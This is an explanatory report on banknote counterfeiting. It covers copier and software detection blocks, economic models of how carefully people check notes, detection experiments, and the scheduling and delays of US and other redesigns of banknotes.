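CDS targets the office worker in the 1993 forecast, who acts on impulse with whatever equipment is nearby. A message interrupts the attempt and warns that it is illegal, which may be enough to stop someone who was only trying it out. The National Research Council wrote in its 2006 report that such blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting", but that a determined hacker could defeat them. It also warned that a badly designed block could interfere with the equipment's normal operation.

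The system does little against professionals who run their own presses. It works only in products that include it and on notes that carry the watermark. Secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone who buys the software can test how it responds, as Murdoch did.

Nobody has published data showing how many fakes CDS prevents, and police statistics don't record people who give up at the warning message. The Council based its "undoubtedly" on reasoning about how casual counterfeiters behave, and acknowledged in its report that nobody had measured the flows needed to judge any single feature. The Federal Reserve would not say how many companies had adopted the system, citing confidentiality agreements.

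The available figures don't show whether CDS reduced counterfeiting. The value of fakes passed in the United States rose from $43.6 million in fiscal 2004 to $56.2 million in fiscal 2005, soon after the launch. But households replace their equipment slowly, and the figure might have risen further without CDS. Digital counterfeiting clearly continued. In 2013 the US government recovered more than $88 million in fakes, over half of it made on ink-jet or laser printers, according to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

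The digital share of fakes is a particularly poor measure of success. If 98 of every 100 fakes are digital and a block prevents half of those, 49 digital fakes and 2 others remain. The digital share is still 96 percent, even though total counterfeiting has fallen by almost half.

### Why a few manufacturers were enough

A counterfeiter can avoid a voluntary system by finding a product without it, but opportunists mostly don't look for one. The National Research Council defined them as people using equipment they had acquired for legitimate reasons, so the system's effect on them depends on how many ordinary homes and offices have the detector. A few large companies supplied much of that equipment, so agreements with them could reach a large part of the public. In the 1990s the copier industry was almost entirely Japanese and negotiated through a single trade association, and Adobe was the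 leading seller of graphics software.

Copying a note on a computer also takes several steps, and a block at any one of them can interrupt the attempt. Detectors at several steps therefore cover more people than detectors at one, even if coverage at each step is partial, as with layered features on a note. If half of all scanners, half of all image programs and half of all printers contained a detector, and people owned them in random combinations, only one in eight people trying to copy a note would have no detector in any of the three. But if all three used the same detector, an image that escaped one would probably escape the others too.

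The manufacturers had reasons to cooperate. The code was free, Adobe said it slowed Photoshop by only a fraction of a second, and rival programs also blocked banknotes, so a company that adopted it had less reason to fear losing customers. They may also have wanted to avoid regulation. *Tracking dots in printers* argues that copier manufacturers volunteered because they feared being forced to act. The 1995 minutes give this some support, since SSG-2 had proposed that each country consider legislation requiring copiers to include the new features. In 2004 the European Central Bank was seeking European Union rules that would make CDS compulsory for manufacturers and importers, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*.

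## Whether the public checks its money

Detection software keeps some people from printing fakes. Once a fake exists, the public features on genuine notes protect people only if somebody looks for them, and most people rarely do. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 14 percent of 250 consumers questioned in Germany and the Netherlands had checked a note in the previous six months. The RCMP has told Canadians that if they always check, their chances of getting stuck with a fake are "virtually zero". That advice can be reasonable, and so can ignoring it, because fakes are rare and checking takes time. Quercioli and Smith built their model around this trade-off.

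### What makes people look

In the model, notes of face value D change hands once in every period, and a share k of the notes that people offer is fake. The person receiving a note chooses how much effort, e, to spend on examining it, with effort measured in money. The counterfeiter chooses the quality of the fake, q. Together, effort and quality determine the chance v that the receiver catches a fake:

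v = V(e, q)

The chance of catching a fake rises with the effort put into checking and falls with the fake's quality, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. Quercioli and Smith also assume that only the ratio of effort to quality matters, so a fake that is twice as good takes twice the effort to catch equally often.

A receiver loses money only if the note is fake, the receiver misses it, and somebody catches it when the receiver tries to spend or deposit it. If d is the chance of being caught at that last step, the receiver's total expected cost is

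e + k × (1 − v) × d × D

and the receiver chooses the effort that makes this as small as possible. At that point, one more cent of effort saves exactly one cent of expected loss. The hot potato game between holders works through d. If nobody else ever looked, d would be zero and examining a note would be a waste of time. As d rises, so does the effort worth making.

A counterfeiter prints n notes. Leaving aside those that the police seize, a share 1 − v gets past the first receiver, and the profit is

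n × D × (1 − v) − c(q) − L

where c(q) is the cost of producing fakes of quality q and L is the expected punishment. Anyone can become a counterfeiter, so if this profit is positive, more people start printing. Fakes become more common, receivers look harder, and more fakes fail, until the profit is zero. The counterfeiters' costs therefore determine how hard the public has to look, and the share of fakes settles at whatever level makes people willing to look that hard.

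If the face value rose and people checked no harder than before, counterfeiting would become profitable. Counterfeiters would change the quality of their fakes only to earn more, so changes in quality could not remove the profit. Checking effort therefore has to rise with face value. The quality of fakes rises too, since each extra fake that passes because of better printing now earns more, and closer checking makes better printing more useful.

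To see why effort rises faster than quality, set the profit to zero and rearrange:

1 − v = (c(q) + L) / (n × D)

The left side is the share of fakes that get through, and the right side is the average cost of a fake as a fraction of its face value. The punishment is the same for every denomination, so it is a smaller fraction of a larger note's value. Counterfeiters spend part of this gain on quality, but the rest would be profit unless more fakes failed, so v has to rise. If effort grew only as fast as quality, v would stay the same, so effort has to grow faster.

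Quercioli and Smith illustrate this with specific functions, c(q) = q⁵ and e = q × v³, for a counterfeiter who prints two notes and faces an expected punishment of 10. The solution is v = 15/16 × (1 − 5/D) and q⁵ = (D − 5)/8, which gives these values:

| Face value | Quality of the fake | Checking effort | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 47% |
| 20 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 70% |
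| 100 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 89% |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. From 20 to 100, quality rises by 45 percent and effort nearly triples. Nobody forges notes worth 5 or less, because even if both notes passed, the proceeds would at most offset the punishment.

American records fit the pattern reasonably well. In figures that Quercioli and Smith cite, high-quality fakes made up 73.6 percent of the counterfeit $100 notes passed to the public, 19.2 percent of the $50s and less than 3 percent of smaller notes. Their own data imply that about two-thirds of fake $5 notes reached the public before anyone seized them, but only about a third of fake $100s. If quality had been the same for every denomination, the model would predict a much steeper fall, since a fake worth twenty times as much could fail far more often before the counterfeiter lost money.

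In the model, heavier punishment reduces counterfeiting, but people respond by checking less. If checking becomes easier, people catch more fakes with less effort, and counterfeiting falls.

Fung and Shao (2011), in the Bank of Canada working paper *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*, reach the opposite conclusion about the cost of checking. In their model, sellers can stay out of the market, and those who enter either pay a fixed cost to verify money or don't verify it. When verification becomes more expensive, sellers enter only if more buyers carry genuine money, so the equilibrium has less counterfeiting, a result Fung and Shao acknowledge seems counterintuitive. They also assume that every fake disappears at the end of the period, so nobody can unknowingly pass one on. Quercioli and Smith's assumptions seem closer to the truth for everyday purchases, because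 a grocer may refuse $100 notes for a while but is unlikely to close when ultraviolet lamps become more expensive.

### What a glance is worth

The US Treasury estimated from 2005 data that one note in 10,000 was fake. At that rate, someone who accepts a $20 note without looking loses at most $20/10,000, or 0.2 cents, on average. If their time is worth $20 an hour, that is equivalent to 0.36 seconds. At one fake in 40,000, Judson's upper limit for 2023, the expected loss is 0.05 cents, or 0.09 seconds. Even a $100 note is worth less than half a second of checking at this lower rate.

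These are upper limits, because a glance doesn't catch every fake, and a fake that nobody notices costs its holder nothing. Quercioli and Smith estimated the cost of checking from the rate at which people found fakes. For the $100 note, they put the marginal cost (the cost of additional checking relative to the detection it adds) at no more than about a quarter of a cent. Their model assumes that checking becomes steadily less productive, so the total effort is worth at most half of that. At $20 an hour, this is under a quarter of a second of checking.

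Shops handle more cash, but checking every note wouldn't save them money either. According to van der Horst and colleagues, a retailer receives about 120 notes a day, and six seconds should be enough to recognize a fake. Checking every note would therefore take 12 minutes a day and cost $4 in wages at $20 an hour. If all 120 were $20 notes and one in 40,000 was fake, catching every fake would save the shop an average of 6 cents a day. At that wage, a six-second check of a $20 note would pay for itself only if about one in 600 were fake.

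Low counterfeiting therefore weakens the checking that helped to produce it. In the model, checking doesn't collapse, because if people quit looking, counterfeiting would become profitable again, fakes would spread and people would resume checking. But Quercioli and Smith describe only the resulting steady state and leave out how long the public would take to notice the change, and whether people who hadn't looked at a security feature for ten years would still know what to look for.

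Counterfeiters in Canada may have exploited a public that had stopped worrying about fakes. *Le Sondage sur la confiance dans les billets de banque* (2004), a telephone survey of 2,022 Canadians, found that 72 percent of respondents thought counterfeiting was a problem in January 2004. Counterfeiting peaked that year at almost 500 ppm, according to Fung and Shao. CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026), an article in a trade publication for convenience stores, reports that by 2024 the rate was 9 ppm and about 95 percent of Canadians were confident that their notes were genuine. Police then seized 143,004 fakes in 2025, up from 46,988 the year before. But seizures reflect police work more than how often people accept fakes at the till, and an RCMP spokesperson linked similar increases abroad to better printing technology and changing methods.

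### How well people do when they try

Van der Horst and colleagues, who worked for the Dutch and German central banks, tested how well people can detect fakes by hand. The 250 consumers and 261 cashiers each sorted 200 euro banknotes, in five stacks of 40. Twenty of the notes were fakes that the banks had recovered from circulation, most of them fairly deceptive. Participants knew that every stack contained at least one fake, and they had no time limit.

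Consumers caught 79 percent of the fakes and wrongly rejected 8.3 percent of the genuine notes, while cashiers caught 88 percent and wrongly rejected 4.8 percent. Consumers took 6.3 seconds per note on average and reported using between two and three features. Older people did significantly worse than younger ones.

The study mainly tested whether clean notes make fakes easier to spot, as central banks often argue when they replace dirty ones. Some participants received a clean set of notes and others a more soiled one. With the clean set, cashiers caught 0.87 more fakes out of 20, while consumers showed no significant improvement. But people also rejected more genuine notes when the set was clean, so they were more suspicious but no better at telling genuine notes from fakes. The cashiers' advantage also faded with practice. Familiarity seems to have affected people's judgments, since they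 rejected 14.7 percent of the genuine notes that looked brand new, compared with 6.5 percent of genuine notes overall.

Earlier experiments produced broadly similar results. In 2004 a team from Dalhousie University tested Canadian notes for the Bank of Canada, showing people one note at a time for up to seven seconds. Van der Horst and colleagues report that members of the public caught 69 percent of the fakes and correctly accepted 84 percent of the genuine notes, although some received training partway through. When the team tested features separately, people did best with a reflective patch and worst with a hidden number. Cash handlers were right 74 percent of the time by touch alone.

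The effect of training is harder to assess. In a 2006 Dutch study by Jonker and colleagues, consumers caught 92 percent of the fakes, and half of the consumers had been trained beforehand. But all participants also learned their scores after each round, and a third of the notes were fake. Untrained consumers caught 83 percent in the first round, so training can account for only part of the difference between the 92 percent and van der Horst's 79 percent.

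In all these experiments, fakes are far more common than in real life. In the German and Dutch test, one note in ten was fake, about 4,000 times Judson's upper limit of one in 40,000 for the United States. At that lower rate, equally accurate consumers would wrongly reject about 4,200 genuine notes for every fake they caught, and cashiers about 2,200. No shop could reject that many genuine notes, so people have to be much less suspicious at the till than in the laboratory.

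Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from suspicion, gives an idea of how many more fakes they would then miss. It measures ability by a number called d′:

d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine notes rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The average results above give a d′ of about 2.2 for consumers and 2.8 for cashiers. If they kept the same ability but wrongly rejected only one genuine note in 1,000, consumers would catch about 18 percent of fakes and cashiers about 40 percent. These figures depend on the far ends of the bell curve, where the theory is least reliable, but they show that people can do well in a test and still miss most fakes in ordinary use.

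Central banks run such tests mainly to compare designs, and the excess of fakes matters less for that purpose. In the Bank of Canada's method, described in Firth and Balodis's *Designing better banknotes*, each participant examines 300 samples, of which 20 percent are fake, compared with less than 0.005 percent of notes in circulation. The Bank considered 20 percent the lowest share that would give statistically useful results. To test a single feature, such as the watermark, the researchers cover the rest of the note with a cardboard mask.

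To score a feature, the Bank subtracts the share of genuine notes rejected from the share of fakes caught, and it compares trained people with untrained people. If both groups score well, the feature suits the general public. If only the trained group does, the feature may still be useful to bank tellers or the police. The polymer design that Canada adopted in 2011 performed best among the candidates. For new designs, though, the Bank has to make the fakes itself, and a counterfeiter may find a method that its staff did not think of.

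*Four Nations Cognitive Research*, by Raymond, Dodgson and colleagues, is the most detailed recent work. The central banks of the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom took part in the program, which tested more than 450 people in the four countries, using fakes that experts had matched for quality. People could detect fakes with reasonable accuracy after seeing a note for half a second or less. Longer viewing helped with some currencies but not others. The brain's electrical response to fakes differed from its response to real notes after about a tenth of a second.

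Raymond and Dodgson explain these results with a model in which the brain compares the note with a stored impression of genuine ones, without the person deciding to check. If something doesn't match, the person becomes suspicious and looks more closely, but if nothing seems wrong in the first half second, they will probably accept the note. Where people look during that time matters. In a study of more than 160 people, those who looked early at the main security feature were more accurate than those who looked at other parts of the design, especially the portrait.

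This account fits the arithmetic on attention better than it may seem to. The expected loss on a $20 note would not justify a half-second check, but people have to glance at a note anyway to see what it is worth, so the first check takes no extra time. An issuer can improve that check by designing notes so that a fake immediately looks or feels wrong. A feature that requires people to hold the note up to a light helps only those who are already suspicious. However, the participants knew they were looking for fakes, while the model is about people who assume that their money is genuine.

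### The fakes that pass anyway

According to Judson, nearly 90 percent of fake US notes of $20 and below are of low quality, typically made on an ink-jet printer or copier with little or no attempt to imitate the security features. High-quality fakes in these denominations cost the public less than $2 million in fiscal 2023. Someone accepted every one of the low-quality notes, and such notes would be worthless to counterfeiters if most people caught four fakes in five.

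Europe has the same problem. The ECB says most counterfeit euros are easy to detect because their security features are missing or very poorly imitated. Germany's Bundesbank withdrew just under 68,000 fakes in 2025, and its *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports that some had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them. Counterfeiters used to pass such notes mainly as €10s and €20s, but more of them are now €50s. This shift seems to count against the idea that people look carefully at larger notes, though people may no longer think of a €50 as a large note.

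The fakes that reach the Federal Reserve are further evidence that people neglect small notes. Quercioli and Smith found in data for 1998, 2002 and 2005 that, for notes from $1 to $50, the lower the face value, the larger the share of discovered fakes that had reached the Federal Reserve. Fakes of low denominations are the crudest, so one would expect the public and the banks to catch nearly all of them first. Quercioli and Smith attribute the pattern to people barely looking at small notes. They think the $100 breaks the pattern because banks miss more of its high-quality fakes.

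Judson appears to contradict this, but the two comparisons measure different things. The Federal Reserve finds fewer fakes per million small notes than per million $100s, and Judson suggests that people catch the crude fakes before they reach the Federal Reserve. Judson compares fakes with all the notes that the Federal Reserve processes, while Quercioli and Smith compare the Federal Reserve's finds with everybody's finds. Fake $5 notes may be rare, and a large share of them may still get past the public.

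Shops sometimes accept crude fakes knowingly. According to Judson, some retailers can detect fakes but tell their staff to accept them because a confrontation could turn violent or drive away other customers. For a large chain, losing $20 is a small loss compared with either risk. Records of passed fakes don't distinguish these cases from mistakes.

The prevalence of crude fakes can look like proof that public features have failed. At the first handover they often do fail. But the features still limit what a counterfeiter can do with a cheap printer. The fake has to go to somebody who isn't looking, and then it faces the same test again at the next handover. If each handover exposed 40 percent of fakes, the rate calculated above for cautious cashiers, the average fake would last two or three transactions, close to what Secret Service investigators observe. (Bank machines end some of those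 lives, so people cannot take all the credit.)

The evidence that security features shift fakes toward inattentive people is strongest for small notes, which account for a minor part of the losses. Of the $102 million in fakes passed in the United States in fiscal 2023, $76 million was in $100 notes. A feature on the $100 has to help people tell real notes from better fakes, while one on the $20 mainly has to get people to notice it.

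### Machines at the bank and the till

Whether people check their notes may matter less if machines do it for them, since a good machine checks the thousandth note of the day as thoroughly as the first. Van der Horst and colleagues report that about 80 percent of Dutch retailers who say they check notes use a device. Some of the cashiers in their experiment had never checked a note by hand. The ECB publicizes machines that have passed its tests.

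Most of the machines are in the wrong place to protect the person who takes the fake. A bank's counter finds it after the shop has accepted it, and the shop bears the loss. This gives shops a reason to check that they would otherwise lack. In the model, the chance that a missed fake costs its holder money is

d = b × a + (1 − b) × v

where b is the chance that the holder takes the note to a bank and a is the chance that the bank catches it. With the values that Quercioli and Smith use for illustration, b = 1/4 and a = 4/5, a missed fake has a 20 percent chance of costing its holder money even if no other member of the public ever looks. A bank machine therefore adds to the reward for human checking.

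A detector at the till, by contrast, can stop a fake before the shop accepts it. But the Bank of Canada has warned retailers that these machines often verify only one feature, and it recommends checking two or three. A shop that relies only on an ultraviolet lamp gets no protection from the note's other features. Banks miss some fakes too. A counterfeit specialist at the Bank of Canada told Quercioli and Smith that cash machines sometimes dispense them.

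People also receive cash where there is no machine to check it, for example at a market stall or when selling a used bicycle. Individuals and businesses once caught 78 percent of Canadian fakes. Shops' own detectors found some of these, but the share is too large to attribute to bank machines.

### Teaching people to look

Central banks respond mostly with education. The Bundesbank gives free courses to banks, retailers and anyone else interested. The Bank of Canada's *Bank notes* page offers retailers free training materials and seminars. The bank focuses on shops because, it says, most counterfeits enter circulation at a retail point of sale. In an earlier campaign for cashiers, it picked out four features that were easy to check and admitted that if people don't use the features, "even relatively poor-quality counterfeits will pass".

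Judson gives public education part of the credit for the fall in counterfeiting in the United States. This is plausible, but better notes arrived in the same years, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Judson also argues that minimal vigilance would virtually rule out losses for US residents. That is probably true for small notes, because most of the fakes are bad. But people won't necessarily be vigilant, since even a minimal check of every note may take more effort than the few cents a year it saves are worth.

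A campaign that only urges people to be careful is therefore asking for something that isn't worth the effort to them. It could also make them more suspicious, as the clean notes did in the German and Dutch experiment, and lead them to refuse more genuine money. Teaching a faster check is more likely to work. A cashier who learns to recognize the feel of raised ink can check notes while counting change, with almost no extra time. In Quercioli and Smith's model, easier checking catches more fakes and reduces counterfeiting.

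Training staff to check notes can also move counterfeiting from one shop to another. The Bank of Canada has warned shops that they become potential targets if counterfeiters believe they don't routinely check notes. If only half the shops on a street train their staff, counterfeiters who hear about it can go to the other half, so some of the trained shops' gain is the other shops' loss. Counterfeiting falls overall only if so many shops check notes that finding a careless one takes effort or adds risk.

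The German and Dutch experiment also suggests that practice might work as training, since detection rates rose considerably as participants worked through the five stacks. Cashiers get little such practice at work, because one who handles 120 notes a day would meet a fake about once a year if one note in 40,000 were counterfeit. Van der Horst and colleagues recommend aiming campaigns at older people in particular, since they detect fewer fakes and use cash more often.

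## How issuers decide when to redesign

Training helps people use the features already on a note, but it cannot make a feature secure again once counterfeiters have learned to copy it. Eventually the issuer has to replace the design. Under a calendar policy, it replaces each series after a set number of years, regardless of how much counterfeiting there is. Under a trigger policy, it starts a redesign when counterfeiting passes a threshold. An issuer can also keep a reserve of tested features, or even a complete series, that it can issue quickly if a threat appears. Most issuers combine these policies.

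### Calendars, triggers and reserves in practice

Japan comes closest to redesigning its notes on a fixed schedule. It issued new notes in 1984, 2004 and July 2024, and its finance ministry announced the latest series five years ahead. Counterfeiting in Japan was already among the lowest in the world, so a policy of redesigning only in response to counterfeiting would have given the ministry no reason to act. The case for the change was preventive, since printing technology improves over twenty years even if no one has yet used it to counterfeit yen.

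Switzerland's interval is similar but less regular. The Swiss National Bank began issuing its eighth series in 1995 and its ninth in 2016, about six years late because of production problems. It began work on a tenth series in 2024 and does not expect to issue it before the early 2030s. The euro's first interval was shorter. The first notes appeared in 2002 and their replacements between 2013 and 2019, one or two denominations at a time. The ECB started planning a third series in 2021, intending to choose the designs by the end of 2026 and issue the notes some years later.

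Canada has come closer to having a trigger for redesign. When counterfeiting approached 500 ppm in 2004, the Bank of Canada was already adding a metallic stripe and other features to its larger notes. It then reissued the $10 in 2005 and the $5 in 2006 with the same protection, although both designs were less than five years old. It also set public targets, first to bring counterfeiting below 100 ppm by 2009 and later to keep it below 30 ppm. These targets put pressure on the Bank but didn't oblige it to redesign a note if counterfeiting exceeded them.

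Canada's latest redesign would not have met such a trigger. In September 2026 the Bank of Canada (2026) unveiled a vertical $20 with a portrait of King Charles III, to replace the 2012 design. Canadians accepted fewer than 18 fakes per million genuine notes in 2025, even assuming that the number of genuine notes had not grown since 2020. The age of the old note and the change of monarch explain the timing better than the counterfeiting rate does.

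The clearest example of a reserve is again Swiss. In 1984 the Swiss National Bank printed a complete seventh series and stored it, to be issued only if an emergency, such as a wave of good forgeries, made the sixth series unsafe. That never happened, and the bank eventually gave up the idea of a reserve series and destroyed the notes. A reserve is expensive, and its notes become easier to counterfeit while in storage because counterfeiters' equipment keeps improving. The National Research Council's 1993 proposal to print some features on notes without announcing them was a cheaper version of the same policy.

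### The American schedule

The United States publicly set a schedule for redesigning its banknotes and then fell far behind it. Treasury Secretary John Snow announced in the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *$10 Note Gets a New Look* (2005) that the government expected to update its currency every seven to ten years. The table compares that goal with the current plan.

| Note | Last redesign issued | Due under the seven-to-ten-year goal | Current plan | Planned interval |
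|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | October 2003 | 2010–2013 | 2030 | 27 years |
| $50 | September 2004 | 2011–2014 | 2028 | 24 years |
| $10 | March 2006 | 2013–2016 | 2026 | 20 years |
| $5 | March 2008 | 2015–2018 | 2032 | 24 years |
| $100 | October 2013 | 2020–2023 | 2034 | 21 years |

A lawsuit has left an unusually detailed record of what went wrong. The American Council of the Blind sued the Treasury in 2002 because blind people could not tell US notes apart. In 2008 a federal court ordered the Treasury to make each denomination accessible by its next redesign and to report on its progress every six months. When the Council asked for firm deadlines, Chief Judge Howell reviewed the reports in *American Council of the Blind et al v. O'Neill et al* (2019).

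The goal never had legal force. The law requires the Treasury to engrave its plates "in the best manner to guard against counterfeits" but sets no date. The Treasury's lawyers nevertheless told the court in 2008 that seven to ten years was the standard, because counterfeiters' technology was advancing so fast. In 2012 the Treasury repeated the goal but admitted it had no timetable for the next redesign. A year later it projected that a new $10 would appear in 2020. It chose to redesign the $10 first partly because people use it often, which makes it a good test, and partly because the bureau prints relatively few, so a difficult new design would disrupt production less.

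In February 2016 the Treasury withdrew the 2020 date for the new $10 because it had learned of "significant developments in counterfeiting technology" that threatened the long-term effectiveness of the planned features. The government would have to invent additional ones, and in May it set a new target of 2026. The news delayed the redesign by six years, rather than bringing it forward as a trigger policy would have, because the government had no tested features in reserve. Issuing the 2020 design anyway would have meant paying for a full redesign that counterfeiters might soon beat.

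The Federal Reserve writes that the current sequence and its dates have been "in development" since 2011, which is only loosely true because the date for the $10 moved by six years in 2016. The Treasury told the court in 2018 that it had changed the order of the denominations after reassessing the threats. So the government plans redesigns on a schedule, but it monitors each denomination and revises the schedule in response to threats.

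### Why a new US note takes so long

The Advanced Counterfeit Deterrence Steering Committee, which includes officials from the Treasury, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service, recommends designs to the Treasury secretary. The secretary makes the final decision on the design, and bureau officials told the American Council of the Blind that the Federal Reserve Board makes the final decision on production. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve must therefore both agree to a redesign at the end of a long process.

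Research takes up most of the time needed to redesign a note. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing estimates that new security features take more than a decade of research and development, followed by years of work to integrate them into a note. The bureau prints test notes, studies what went wrong, changes the design, ink, paper or press, and prints again. It may also have to buy new equipment and test it at full production speed. The U.S. Treasury Department's fiscal 2027 budget summary, *Bureau of Engraving and Printing*, includes plans for 46 new machines, including intaglio presses and inspection systems. A bureau employee quoted by TRT Afrika estimated that a new note takes six to eight years, but that may leave out the early research on security features.

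Requirements for a banknote can conflict, as the bureau found when it tried to add a raised mark for blind people. In early tests with small groups, a mark 140 microns high (about a seventh of a millimeter) let users identify notes correctly up to 90 percent of the time. But notes with a mark that high did not work in high-speed counting machines. The bureau lowered the mark to 90 microns, and accuracy in later tests ranged from 65 to 82 percent. Every feature also has to survive crumpling, laundering and soaking in chemicals. The bureau then has to check that the mark doesn't hide or damage any security feature, and repeat the check for each denomination because the features are in different places.

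In 2019 the Treasury estimated that adding the mark to the existing $10, with no other change, would take at least three years. The estimate included about a year to integrate the mark with the rest of the note, a year to show that the presses could produce it in volume, and two years for machine makers to adapt, with some of the work overlapping. The court refused to impose the Council's deadlines, partly because this work would have delayed the more secure notes by two years or more.

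Machine manufacturers now get more time to prepare for a new note. For the $10 issued in March 2006, the bureau gave them the first test notes in February 2005 and the final version in August, seven months before the launch. Manufacturers asked for at least two years with the final version of the raised mark. The Federal Reserve also has to prepare its equipment, including 128 high-speed machines that authenticate notes and sort out worn ones. If any of these machines jams on a new feature, engineers have to change the machine or the note and start testing again.

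Testing missed a problem with the new $100 note. The Federal Reserve planned to issue it in February 2011 but postponed it in October 2010 because some of the paper was creasing during printing and leaving blank gaps on the notes. The Treasury later told the court that several of the new features had caused "significant manufacturing issues that the BEP did not foresee". The note was issued in October 2013, two years and eight months late. Features that are hard to forge are often also hard to manufacture, and the bureau has to produce them on billions of notes.

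### Whether the new $10 has arrived

The new $10 note, which the government calls the Catalyst $10, will almost certainly miss its 2026 issue date. The Federal Reserve said in its print order for 2024 that production would have to start in 2025 for the note to be issued in 2026. A year later, it was still setting aside production capacity to meet that date. But the U.S. Treasury Department's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), filed with the court in March, said only that the note was on schedule for production in 2026 and gave no issue date.

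Other official documents are less specific. The Federal Reserve (2025) did not mention the new note in its print order for 2026. It ordered between 102 million and 563 million $10 notes, a range wide enough to cover the year with or without a launch, but it did not explain the range. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) ordered 173 million to 198 million $10 notes for 2027, again without mentioning a new design. The Treasury's budget for fiscal 2027 describes the next family of notes as still in development.

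By early December 2026 the government had apparently neither unveiled nor issued the note. Issue usually follows unveiling by six to eight months, so even a December unveiling would put the launch in the summer of 2027. If the later notes keep their two-year spacing, they will be delayed too.

### Disputes over portraits

Most public argument about American redesigns is about whose face appears on the note. In April 2016 Treasury Secretary Jack Lew announced that the abolitionist Harriet Tubman would replace President Andrew Jackson on the $20. Lew planned to unveil the design in 2020, a hundred years after American women won the right to vote. In 2019 his successor, Steven Mnuchin, told Congress that the Tubman note would probably not circulate until 2028. According to Central Banking's *Trump administration to delay $20 Tubman banknote*, Mnuchin gave "counterfeiting issues" as the primary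 reason for the delay.

Many people suspected that the real reason was political, but the court record supports part of Mnuchin's explanation. The Treasury under Lew had told the court in 2016 that new counterfeiting technology had delayed the first redesigned note to 2026, and the $10 was to come before the $20. So no new $20 was going to circulate in 2020, regardless of whose portrait was on it. But neither the delay in the security features nor the counterfeiting threat can explain why the government later dropped the portrait.

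The security work continued during the dispute. In June 2019 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2019) said that it and the committee remained focused on security features for the next redesign. The bureau tested raised marks on notes throughout Mnuchin's term. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Mannion (2026), calls that term a four-year pause in the project, which may be a fair description of the plan to honor Tubman but not of the security work. The members also object to a statement by Scott Bessent, a later Treasury secretary, that the Treasury isn't presently moving forward with the Tubman redesign.

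More recently, the bureau came under pressure from Treasury appointees who wanted a $250 note with a portrait of President Trump for the country's 250th anniversary, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Congress had not passed the bill to allow it, and no living person has appeared on US currency since 1866. Patricia Solimene, the bureau's director, and other staff repeatedly warned that the note would take years longer than the appointees expected. The Treasury removed Solimene as director in April 2026. She told colleagues that the move was not voluntary but did not say why it was made. In *The $250 question*, Coin World asked whether the reforms the bureau made after its trouble with the $100 would hold up under this kind of pressure.

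A new portrait does little by itself to stop counterfeiters, but it can affect when security work happens. A commemorative note can delay a more secure $10 because both need the same designers, presses and test machines. A new portrait can also give an issuer an occasion to update the rest of the design, as the new king's portrait may have done in Canada.

### A simple formula for the interval

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what an issuer has to weigh. Suppose that a redesign costs K, including the cost of adapting machines, and that the issuer repeats it every T years. The annual rate of loss from counterfeiting starts at zero after each redesign and grows steadily, reaching a × t after t years.

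Over one cycle, the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of the redesign and dividing by the number of years gives

average yearly cost = K/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, because the issuer spreads the cost of the redesign over more years. The second term rises, because old designs stay in use while counterfeiters improve. The total is lowest when one more year of waiting saves exactly as much as it costs, that is, when K/T² = a/2. This gives

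T = √(2K/a)

If a redesign costs $300 million (K) and annual losses grow by $6 million each year (a), then 2K/a is 100 and the best interval is its square root, 10 years.

| Interval | Redesign cost per year | Average losses per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $60 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| 10 years | $30 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 15 years | $20 million | $45 million | $65 million |
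| 20 years | $15 million | $60 million | $75 million |

The total changes slowly near the minimum. Waiting 20 years instead of 10 raises it by only a quarter, so a missed date isn't necessarily a serious problem. Underestimating how fast losses grow is more expensive. If they grow four times as fast, by $24 million a year, the best interval is 5 years and the total is $120 million. An issuer that kept to a 20-year cycle would then have a total of $255 million.

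The formula supports a fixed redesign cycle only if losses grow between redesigns and each redesign resets them. It also assumes that a new design is fully effective at once, although old notes usually remain valid and take years to leave circulation.

In the same model, the threshold for starting a redesign depends on lead time. If a new design takes L years to develop, the issuer has to start work in year T − L to issue it in year T. Annual losses at that point are a × (T − L), so the issuer should start when losses reach that level. With the original numbers, the threshold is $48 million a year for a lead time of two years and $12 million a year for a lead time of eight years.

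With a lead time of 15 years, the formula gives minus $30 million, which means no threshold is low enough. The work should have started five years before the current note was issued, so an issuer that waits for evidence against that note always starts too late. Even if it starts each new design on the day it issues the last one, it can redesign only every 15 years, so it never catches up.

The issuer can avoid this by overlapping its projects, starting a new one every 10 years even though each takes 15. But then the designers have to guess what counterfeiters will be able to do 15 years later. With the new $10, for example, counterfeiting technology overtook the planned features four years before the note was due. A reserve of features that have already passed their tests shortens the lead time itself, because the issuer then mainly needs time to print the notes and adapt the machines. That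 makes a trigger practical again.

### When counterfeiting arrives all at once

The formula assumes that losses grow smoothly, so an issuer can watch them rise and choose when to redesign. But the model in economist Yvan Lengwiler's *A Model of Money Counterfeits* (1997) has equilibria with either no counterfeiting or a lot of it. The model is a game between an issuer, which chooses how secure to make its notes, and a counterfeiter, who decides whether to forge them.

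A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a counterfeiter who has bought presses and inks can make $10 million from a full print run. If the equipment costs $2 million, the run is worth printing. If better security features raise that cost to $9 million, the counterfeiter's profit shrinks to $1 million, but the run is still worth printing and the public loses just as much. If the equipment costs $11 million, nobody prints anything. The issuer therefore wastes money on better features if they leave the equipment cost below $10 million. It should either raise that cost above $10 million or, if doing so would cost more than the losses it prevents, spend as little as possible and accept the counterfeits.

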